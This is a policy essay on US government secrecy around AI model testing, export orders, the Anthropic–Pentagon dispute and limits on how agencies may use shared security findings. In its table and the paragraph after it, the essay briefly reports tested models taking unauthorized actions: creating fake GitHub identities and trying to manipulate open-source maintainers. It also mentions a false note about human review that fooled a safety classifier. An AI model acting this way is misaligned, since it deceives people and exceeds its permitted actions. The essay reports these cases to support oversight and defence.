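In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society that publishes research. He warned that its members could break arms-export law by publishing work on cryptography or presenting it to foreigners. He wrote as a private member of the society, and the NSA denied asking him to write.

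Martin Hellman of Stanford University was due to present several papers at a conference that October. The year before, he and Whitfield Diffie had published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met set up a secret code over an open line. Stanford's lawyers were willing to defend Hellman but less sure they could protect his students, so he read the students' papers aloud while they stood beside him. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the inventors of the RSA cipher stopped mailing copies of their paper for several months while lawyers considered the risk.

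Justice Department lawyers concluded in May 1978 that using the export rules to stop private scientists from publishing their ideas was unconstitutional. The State Department, which administered the rules, didn't clarify them for researchers until 1980.

In April 1978 the patent office issued secrecy orders on two inventions by civilians. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied to patent an encryption device, and Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle had designed a voice scrambler. Anyone who broke such an order risked two years in prison. Davida and his university protested publicly. The government withdrew his order within about two months, but Nicolai's lasted until the autumn.

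The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, then appealed to researchers in public, an unusual step for an agency that rarely acknowledged its work. In an interview with *Science* and a speech in January 1979, he argued that open publication could help foreign governments protect their messages and could expose weaknesses in how the United States protected its own. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a study group that included the NSA's chief lawyer. In 1981 the group recommended a voluntary experiment in which authors could send papers to the NSA before publication and the agency could ask for changes, which authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought the agency had not shown a need for any restraint.

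The review seems to have stopped very little, though nobody can count the papers that researchers decided not to write. The NSA asked for changes to few papers, and researchers could refuse without penalty. In 1989 Xerox agreed to an NSA request not to publish a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the students Hellman had spoken for in 1977, but somebody who had a copy posted it online.

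Nobody can measure how much open publication hurt the NSA either. Inman's fear was reasonable, since strong public encryption does make foreign messages harder to read. But that encryption also came to protect online banking and shopping. Mathematicians at GCHQ had found the main ideas of public-key cryptography by the mid-1970s, and the agency kept them secret until 1997. If American academics had also kept their work secret, civilians might have waited many more years for public-key cryptography.

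The legal question returned in the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, who later helped analyze Dual EC, challenged the requirement that he get a license to publish an encryption program. A federal district court agreed with him in 1996 that software could be protected speech. The case never reached the Supreme Court, and Mark and Scher point out that the ruling doesn't bind future courts.

Meyer's letter had no legal force and may have misread the Constitution, yet two leading universities changed their behavior because of it. AI companies depend on the government for contracts and permissions, so an informal request could easily affect them more.

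### What the government withheld in 2026

In June 2026, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. Unnamed sources described the instruction in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. CAISI continued to test models internally. The White House had already told it to take down its May announcement of agreements with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

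The sources did not claim that a CAISI assessment had revealed anything dangerous. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies were using the halt to gain more control over testing, so the motive may have been partly bureaucratic. In August, members of Congress began asking about the missing reports. The center had still not resumed publishing by November 8, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

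The NSA and its partners decide which models are covered using a classified benchmark with classified thresholds. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, gives as a reason that an adversary who saw the test could work out which exploits the government can and can't detect. She also points out that the secrecy may keep a model's score from its developer's own staff and from the people who defend American infrastructure, unless they hold clearances. The executive order requires no unclassified summary for Congress.

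Keeping the framework for early government access secret is harder to justify, because it isn't classified. Constantin reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. Other leading companies were invited to a White House meeting in August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful were in the room when officials discussed the framework. The framework reportedly applies to closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, without clearly defining either condition. Smaller developers fear that customers will prefer models that appear to have government approval.

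### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a confidential letter ordering it to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, presumably because it had no quick way to check everyone's nationality. Customers couldn't read the order until Bloomberg published it four days later. A report from Amazon about a jailbreak apparently triggered the order, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, which called the decision "entirely arbitrary". Anthropic didn't believe the jailbreak justified the order.

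The order's legal basis was doubtful. Under export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released." Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable's users receive answers but never see the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department could reply that a foreign company might train a copy of the model on enough answers. But the same rules exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though a determined engineer can reverse-engineer it. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia and China, but applied the restriction to nearly all foreigners. A company challenged the order in court on June 23.

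That week more than 100 security experts and executives, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, asked the administration to lift the order. The Associated Press reported that they thought it dangerous to take away the best defensive tools "without a good reason" while adversaries were advancing quickly. Many of them regularly used other models for security work and could continue with those. But teams that had built their process around Mythos lost time, and the people the order was meant to exclude included foreigners who maintain software that Americans depend on.

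The shutdown lasted 19 days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). Unlike the other decisions, which withheld information from defenders, it withheld a tool. The letter's confidentiality made this worse, because customers had no warning and no published standard for judging when the models might return.

### What had changed by December

Defenders had regained access to the models, but little else had become available to them. The framework still seemed to be unpublished in early December. No report shows that CAISSI, as the center is now called, has resumed publishing assessments of particular models, although it did put its name to the October guidance on AI agents.

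The companies that signed the White House accord in September agreed to new deadlines on December 3. According to Reuters, they are to hire outside auditors, form internal monitoring teams, and announce a process for internal controls by the end of the year. An independent committee of each company's board is to review compliance by the end of January 2027. These steps could give civilians more information, but Reuters mentions no commitment to publish the auditors' findings.

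### The case for keeping findings secret

A working exploit for an unpatched flaw helps attackers immediately, but most defenders can do little with it except switch off the affected product. Detailed biological results also help attackers more than defenders. A list of the mistakes that stopped novices in a laboratory trial, for example, would show an attacker what to avoid, but a hospital has no use for it.

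Tests also lose their value when they become public. If a developer trains a model on the questions, even by accident because someone posted them online, the model's score can rise without any increase in ability. Under the June order, a developer might also want a low score, since a model below the threshold avoids a review of up to 30 days. The developer would find it easier to train a model to fail a known test than an unknown one.

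Secrecy also encourages developers and spy agencies to share information. A developer is more likely to tell the government about an embarrassing weakness if competitors won't hear about it. A spy agency that has seen a foreign service attacking AI companies can warn them only if the warning won't reveal how it found out.

A famous example of useful secrecy predates the atomic bomb project. In 1940 Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson of Columbia University found that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor, and their colleague Leo Szilard persuaded them not to publish their measurements. Mark and Scher quote a history of classification in which German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Historians disagree about how much this mistake delayed the German program, but the case shows that withholding one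 technical result can matter even after the basic science is public. The physicists acted voluntarily, and few civilians in 1940 could have used the graphite result to protect themselves.

These arguments justify hiding particular technical details, but they are much weaker reasons to hide the rules of a review. De Mooy compares AI testing with older export controls, for which the government published the encryption key lengths and computer performance limits that would trigger a license requirement. Companies could tell whether the rules applied to them, while the government's methods of assessment stayed secret. The NSA could similarly publish the kinds of hacking ability that make a model covered and keep its test questions classified.

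### Defenders outside the room

The volunteers who maintain widely used open-source software rarely have security clearances. Knowing that a new model can reliably exploit a certain kind of error would help them decide which of hundreds of bug reports to fix first, even if they never saw the exploit. The same knowledge could help a hospital's security staff decide whether to take an old system offline before similar models become widely available.

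Some defenders will get early access to models as trusted partners. De Mooy reports that roughly 100 organizations have been approved and that the government has published no criteria for choosing them. Large companies can ask to join, but a volunteer who maintains a small program they all use probably wouldn't know whom to contact.

Allies lose out as well. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain's AISI their newest models until American agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report described in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. AISI had been refused Mythos 5.1 earlier that month, but it did test GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The policy therefore either has exceptions or allows sharing once the American tests are finished. The loss could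 be large, because AISI has found flaws in recent models that the developers did not credit any American agency with finding.

Academics with access to the tests could find mistakes in them. Outsiders identified the possible back door in Dual EC within about a year of its publication, and the TrojAI program published most of its models so that other researchers could build on them. A classified benchmark could overestimate or underestimate a model for years, and only the people who built the benchmark would be able to notice.

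### Who gains from disclosure

Publishing a finding tells attackers and defenders at once, so whether to publish depends on which of them can use it. Let *H* be the harm if attackers knew of a weakness and no defender did. Let *q* be the chance that attackers will learn of it even if the government keeps it secret, and *a* the share of *H* that defenders could prevent if they were told.

With secrecy, the expected harm is *qH*. With publication, attackers certainly know, and the harm that remains is (1 − *a*)*H*. Publication is therefore better when

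*a* > 1 − *q*

Suppose there is a 30% chance that attackers will find a flaw even if it is kept secret. The expected harm under secrecy is then 30% of what an undefended attack would cause. If the flaw is published before a patch exists, defenders might prevent only 10% of the harm, so publication would raise the expected harm to 90%. Once the maker has a patch, defenders might prevent 80%, so publication would lower the expected harm to 20%. As AI makes flaws easier to find, attackers become more likely to discover them anyway, and the case for secrecy weakens.

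Telling only a trusted group about a flaw is a compromise that can leave everyone else worse off. Suppose there is a 30% chance that attackers find the flaw on their own, and a 10% chance that the group leaks it to them if they don't. The chance that attackers know about the flaw then rises from 30% to 37%. For a member that can prevent 80% of the harm, the expected loss falls from 30% to about 7% of the harm from an undefended attack. For a hospital outside the group, it rises to 37%. This is acceptable for a few weeks while the maker writes a patch, but it is harder to justify when the hospital never hears about the problem.

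The calculation is simplified, since publication rarely reaches every attacker or defender, but it still helps distinguish between findings that governments tend to treat alike.

| Kind of finding | Example | Who gains most from publication | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched software flaw | The hypothetical router flaw | Attackers, until there is a patch | Tell the maker at once and the public after the patch |
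| Biological detail | The 14 elements that Reflection's graders looked for in plans | Attackers | Share only with vetted specialists |
| Test questions | The NSA's classified benchmark | Developers who want a different score | Keep secret, but publish what the test covers |
| Way around a safeguard | The false note about human review that fooled Anthropic's classifier | Attackers, then other developers | Tell the developer first and publish once it is fixed |
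| Overall ability | GPT-6 Astra's success in AISI's hardest simulated attacks | Hospitals and other defenders | Publish promptly |
| Unexpected behavior in a test | An agent that deceives real people | Possible victims and other testers | Publish promptly |
| Facts about the review | How many models agencies tested, and for how long | Congress and the public | Publish routinely |

AISI's July tests produced a good example of unexpected behavior worth publishing. Nolan reports that Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions included creating fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and trying to manipulate the people who maintain real projects. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off their cyber safeguards. Maintainers who read AISI's report can be more suspicious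 of strangers offering help, and other testers can check whether their own models could get out of the test environment. An attacker learns little except that such tricks are possible.

The assessments that CAISI used to publish mostly belong in the row on overall ability. If one contained a dangerous detail, the center could have removed it and published the rest. Stopping publication entirely protected a few secrets at most, and it deprived defenders of the general findings.

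### Why silence proves little about diversion

Secrecy also makes diversion hard to detect. No public report shows an agency using a safety tester's finding in an attack. But the finding, its recipients and the attack could all be secret, so there would probably be no public report even if this had happened.

For example, suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that an agency has diverted a finding. If diversion had an 80% chance of becoming public by now, hearing nothing should lower that estimate to about 17%. If that chance were 10%, the estimate should fall only to about 47%.

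Past cases suggest that early exposure is unlikely. Seven years passed between NIST's publication of Dual EC and the leak that revealed its probable purpose, and the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years before thieves exposed it. In both cases, the public found out because someone took the agency's files. CAISI's task force with the NSA is two years old, and the June order is much newer.

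Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal lawbreaking. This rule helps only if diverting defensive work to offensive use is illegal. If no agreement limits what the NSA may do with a finding, using it against a foreign network may be lawful, and the agency can classify the operation for ordinary reasons.

An agency's silence isn't evidence of guilt, and secrecy hurts an agency that has behaved well. According to Nolan, the framework reportedly requires detailed logs of who uses a submitted model. Those logs could show that no offensive unit ever used it, but developers and voters can't take reassurance from them if they aren't allowed to know what the logs contain.

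## Limits on what agencies may do with shared findings

A log of who used a submitted model can reveal a violation only if a law or contract limits the purposes for which the model may be used. An information barrier, which keeps testers and attackers apart, makes this purpose limit harder to break, and careful test design can leave testers with less to pass on. Governments, banks and AI companies have tried all of these measures, so there is some evidence about how they fail.

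### Purpose limits in law

The closest American example is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to share information about cyber threats by protecting them from some lawsuits. Under the act, federal agencies may use what they receive only for cybersecurity purposes, according to *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie.

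The statute lets agencies use the information to protect computer systems, and also to identify the source of a threat, to prevent a specific threat of death or serious economic harm, and to prosecute some crimes. Using a reported router flaw to read a foreign ministry's mail would probably break these limits, but an agency that used the flaw to break into a hacking group's server could argue that it was identifying the source of a threat. The Act also has the Department of Homeland Security pass reports to several other departments, including Defense, so it does not keep the reports from the NSA.

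The Act covers only information that someone outside the federal government has provided. If a CAISI evaluator finds a flaw while testing a company's model, the government has produced the finding itself, so the limit probably doesn't apply.

The Act may apply to much of what companies send to Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for flaws found by AI. Industry groups wrote in July that the administration had made clear that Gold Eagle depends on the Act's protections (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026). If so, the Act supplies part of the defensive-use rule that Gold Eagle otherwise seems to lack. But the executive order that created Gold Eagle, as printed in the Federal Register, also directs it to find flaws itself, and the Act would not cover those.

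As of early December 2026, the Act was in force only through December 11. It first expired at the end of September 2025. Congress restored it that November, let it lapse again for a few days, and renewed it retroactively in February 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House's version of the annual defense bill would extend it through 2035. Senator Rand Paul insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Neither the defense bill nor the next stopgap funding law was settled when Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) described the negotiations.

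A lapse does not remove the limit from information that companies shared earlier, but the limit covers information shared during the gap only if Congress acts retroactively. The 2025 lapse seems to have had little effect on how much companies shared, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*. That was good for defenders, but companies kept sharing for about six weeks without knowing whether the limit would return.

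The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 lets power companies, hospitals and other operators tell the government about their weaknesses. Officials need the operator's written consent to use the details for purposes outside the law's list, with exceptions for criminal cases and for Congress. An official who knowingly discloses the details without authority can be imprisoned for up to a year and must lose the job. But the list ends with the vague phrase "other informational purpose", and the criminal penalty applies to disclosure, so an official who misused the details without disclosing them would be harder to punish.

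Census answers have stricter protection. The Census Bureau may use them only for statistics, and an employee who reveals them can get up to five years in prison. A similar rule existed before the Second World War, but Congress suspended it in March 1942. The bureau gave the Army neighborhood counts of Japanese Americans as the Army prepared to remove them from the West Coast. In 1943 the bureau gave the Treasury Department information on individuals of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The historians Margo Anderson and William Seltzer published the evidence for that disclosure in 2007.

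The 1943 disclosure appears to have been legal, because Congress had changed the law. Lawmakers could remove a purpose limit on AI findings in the same way, during the kind of emergency in which a government would most want an unreported flaw or an unrestricted model.

### Usage policies and testing agreements

A developer's usage policy is a contract term that lists what customers may not do with its models. The policy for ordinary customers usually forbids breaking into computers without permission, but government customers can get exceptions. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

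These terms govern models that a company sells, and much less is known about the terms for testing. NIST has announced CAISI's agreements with developers but does not appear to have published their texts, so outsiders can't tell whether the agreements restrict what other agencies may do with the results. The "use" clause in Executive Order 14409 could allow such a restriction, but the framework written under the order is also unpublished.

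A company can normally sue over a breach of contract, but suing an intelligence agency is much harder. In 1876 the Supreme Court refused to hear a claim for a Civil War spy's unpaid wages because a lawsuit would have exposed a secret arrangement. A testing agreement isn't a contract for spying, but the government can still ask a judge to exclude evidence or dismiss a case that would reveal state secrets. A developer would also have to learn of the breach before it could sue.

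### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department is the best public test of a contractual limit. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the fall of 2025, the department demanded that Anthropic remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

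The uses Anthropic refused did not include offensive cyber operations against foreign targets, so the Pentagon and the NSA could still have used its models to break into foreign networks even if Anthropic had won every point.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept or be designated a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later observed that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger and the second treated it as essential to national security.

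Anthropic did not accept. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. A formal designation followed in early March. It rested on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts.

In August, Lin ruled in the California case that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it. She also found that the company did not fit the first law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The day after the department completed its designation, one of its officials had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

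The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on September 25, by two votes to one. The law behind it covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The majority thought Claude's training might stop it from doing work the department considered necessary. In its view the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law also required malicious intent, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

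The two courts weighed the same incidents differently. The majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin had noted that those researchers were using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

The Pentagon may therefore keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts, but Lin's injunction still blocks the wider ban. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on November 18. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks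 a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The strongest argument against limits like Anthropic's is about reliability in combat. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty during operations. A Pentagon official claimed that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits only if the department called to ask in real time. A commander could reasonably refuse to work that way. But the department could have solved the problem by choosing another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do. It didn't need to try to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor.

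Anthropic also had no way to enforce the limits. The company can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it can't change or shut down a model after delivering it. The version of Claude for national security users includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Anthropic would probably learn of a violation only from a leak or a whistleblower.

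A developer could instead train a model to refuse forbidden work, which would make the limit much harder to ignore. But the appeals court accepted restrictions built into Claude as a reason to exclude Anthropic. If its ruling stands, a company that wants a military customer will have a strong incentive to put its limits only in the contract, where it can't check whether they are followed. Training also doesn't help when a model is tested with its safeguards off.

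### Walls between offices

Separate testing bodies provide some protection, because a developer can work with CAISI or AISI without dealing directly with a spy agency. The protection is weak when NSA staff sit on CAISI's task force. Stronger rules would keep anyone with an operational job off the testing team and bar testers from joining an offensive unit for a year or two afterward. These rules would be much easier to adopt than splitting up the NSA, though they would deprive CAISI of some experienced hackers.

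Banks have used such information barriers for decades. A bank that advises on a merger knows things that its own traders could profit from, so US law requires securities firms to have written procedures to prevent misuse of inside information. The firms restrict access to files, keep lists of companies whose securities staff may not trade, and monitor trades.

The walls between bankers and analysts have sometimes failed badly. In 2003, ten Wall Street firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle charges that their investment bankers had influenced supposedly independent stock research. The settlement barred bankers from helping decide analysts' pay and required a lawyer or compliance officer to be present for many conversations between the two groups. The analysts had been under pressure because they depended on the bankers for money, and an AI testing center whose budget or staff came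 from a spy agency would face similar pressure.

Economists disagree about how much information still gets through. Massimo Massa and Zahid Rehman found in 2008 that mutual funds tended to buy shares in companies that had just borrowed from a bank in the same group as the fund, and that these purchases did unusually well. In 2012, John Griffin, Tao Shu and Selim Topaloglu found little sign that investment banks or their clients traded on inside information. Both teams could look for leaks because trades leave records, but nobody outside an intelligence agency has comparable records of its hacking.

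A wall can also block information that defenders need. Before the attacks of September 2001, rules separated the FBI's intelligence work from its criminal investigations, and many agents misunderstood them. That August, an FBI analyst told a criminal investigator that he couldn't join the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who became one of the hijackers. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the rules would have allowed him to help. A barrier around AI testing should therefore let the NSA warn CAISI about foreign attacks but keep CAISI's findings away from the NSA's operators. The rules also have to be simple enough for tired staff to apply correctly.

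### Limits built into the test

If testers use a model on the developer's own servers, the developer can record every prompt, end access on a set date and keep the weights. But government testers may not want a company to read questions based on classified intelligence, which is one reason to test in a classified environment. There the agency keeps the logs, and the developer has to trust the agency, as Anthropic had to trust the Pentagon. An independent auditor with a security clearance could hold the logs for both sides.

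A deadline ends access to the model, but the agency can still use any flaws that the testers found before it.

Testers can also report scores without including working exploits. If the test is to break into a practice computer and retrieve a secret phrase, software can check the phrase and report a success, so nobody has to read the code the model wrote. If the attack used a real flaw, the software can send the details straight to the product's maker. This works less well when a model claims to have found a flaw that no automatic check can confirm, because a specialist then has to read the claim.

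Cryptography may eventually help. Researchers at the security company Trail of Bits and Johns Hopkins University have used zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing why, to prove that an exploit works without disclosing it. Their early demonstrations involved small programs, and proofs about a whole operating system would be much harder. Even a perfect proof would reveal that the product has a flaw.

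### The router flaw again

Suppose all four kinds of limit are in place when a CAISI evaluation team that includes an NSA specialist comes across the hypothetical router flaw.

The 2015 Act does not restrict an agency's use of the flaw, because no company gave the flaw to the government. A purpose limit written for testing would restrict it, but Congress hasn't passed one. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process might let an agency keep the flaw secret, depending on the process's exceptions and the board's vote.

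The testing agreement allows the government to use the developer's model only for measurement and defense. But if the government uses the model to find a flaw in another company's router, a lawyer could argue that the flaw isn't part of the model and so isn't covered. A careful agreement would cover everything found with the model, including flaws in other companies' products.

Staff rules forbid the specialist from sending the finding to the NSA's operators. He obeys them, but when he returns to the agency six months later, he remembers roughly where the flaw was. If the router is still unpatched, he can mention to a colleague that its message handling is worth checking, and the colleague can have the agency's own AI model search that part of the code. The agency would then record the flaw as an ordinary discovery.

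The technical limits would prevent team members from passing on the exploit if software hid both it and the product's name from all of them. But if a person had to confirm the flaw, at least that person knows about it. Limiting how many people know reduces the risk of a leak. If each has an independent 2% chance of passing on the knowledge, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with five people and 33% with 20.

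Telling the router's maker immediately is still more effective than any of these rules. The rules matter most in the weeks before users install a patch.

### When the government can compel

A limit that binds one part of a government may not bind the rest. CAISI can promise a developer that it will use findings only for defense, but it can't stop the president or Congress from changing the rules. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act shows that officials will at least consider forcing a company to drop its conditions. Courts might not have allowed that, but a company with less money than Anthropic might have given in before a court ruled.

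Orders can also be secret. In early 2025 the British government reportedly used the Investigatory Powers Act to demand access to encrypted backups that Apple stores for its users. Companies generally may not reveal that they have received such an order. A promise from AISI would not prevent another part of the British government from issuing a similar order to an AI developer.

Classification could create a similar problem in the United States. If evaluators write up the router flaw in a classified report, the developer may no longer be free to warn the router's maker. The testing agreement should therefore let the developer report any flaw immediately, before officials decide how to classify the results.

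### Who could check

The developer can't inspect a classified agency by itself, so it depends on people with clearances and a right to see the records.

| Reviewer | What it could verify | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA's inspector general | Who opened test results, who changed jobs, and when operators first recorded a flaw | A hint passed in conversation |
| Congressional committees | Whether a purpose limit exists and how often agencies made exceptions | Where a particular exploit came from |
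| Cleared outside reviewers | Whether technical limits work, and whether a sample of findings later appeared in operations | Anything the agency doesn't show them |

Inspectors general are best placed to find a specific violation, because they can question staff and read operational files. The 2015 Act already requires several of them to report jointly every two years on matters including whether agencies later used shared information appropriately. But they can miss many violations. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general told a senator that staff had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance powers in 12 cases since 2003, some of which came to light only because the person confessed. The president can also dismiss inspectors general, and President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's.

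Congress has more power but sees less detail. The Pentagon must tell the defense committees about sensitive military cyber operations within 48 hours, but such a notice is unlikely to explain how operators learned of a flaw. The notices about Anthropic also lacked detail. The law required the department to consider milder measures before designating the company, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Hegseth's letters to the committees did not describe any. Congress may also find it harder to ask companies directly. Trump has told federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information and to work with it on those requests, according to a news item carried with Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*.

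Outsiders with security clearances could be more independent than agency staff and have technical skills that congressional committees lack. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, has examined classified NSA programs and published detailed reports on them. But its remit is counterterrorism, and in January 2025 Trump removed three of its members, leaving too few for it to begin new work. Reviewers of AI testing would need protection from dismissal and a legal right to see records.

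Any of these reviewers would struggle to prove where an exploit came from, but they could look for a pattern. CAISI could keep a dated list, hidden from the NSA's operators, of every flaw found in joint tests. Each year, the inspector general could check how many of those flaws the operators had acquired since the tests, and do the same for flaws found in private tests without the NSA. If operators had acquired 5% of the flaws from private tests but 20% of those from joint tests, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, as long as the lists were long and covered similar software. The comparison could reveal that operators had received unlogged hints, though too late to stop the operations that used them.
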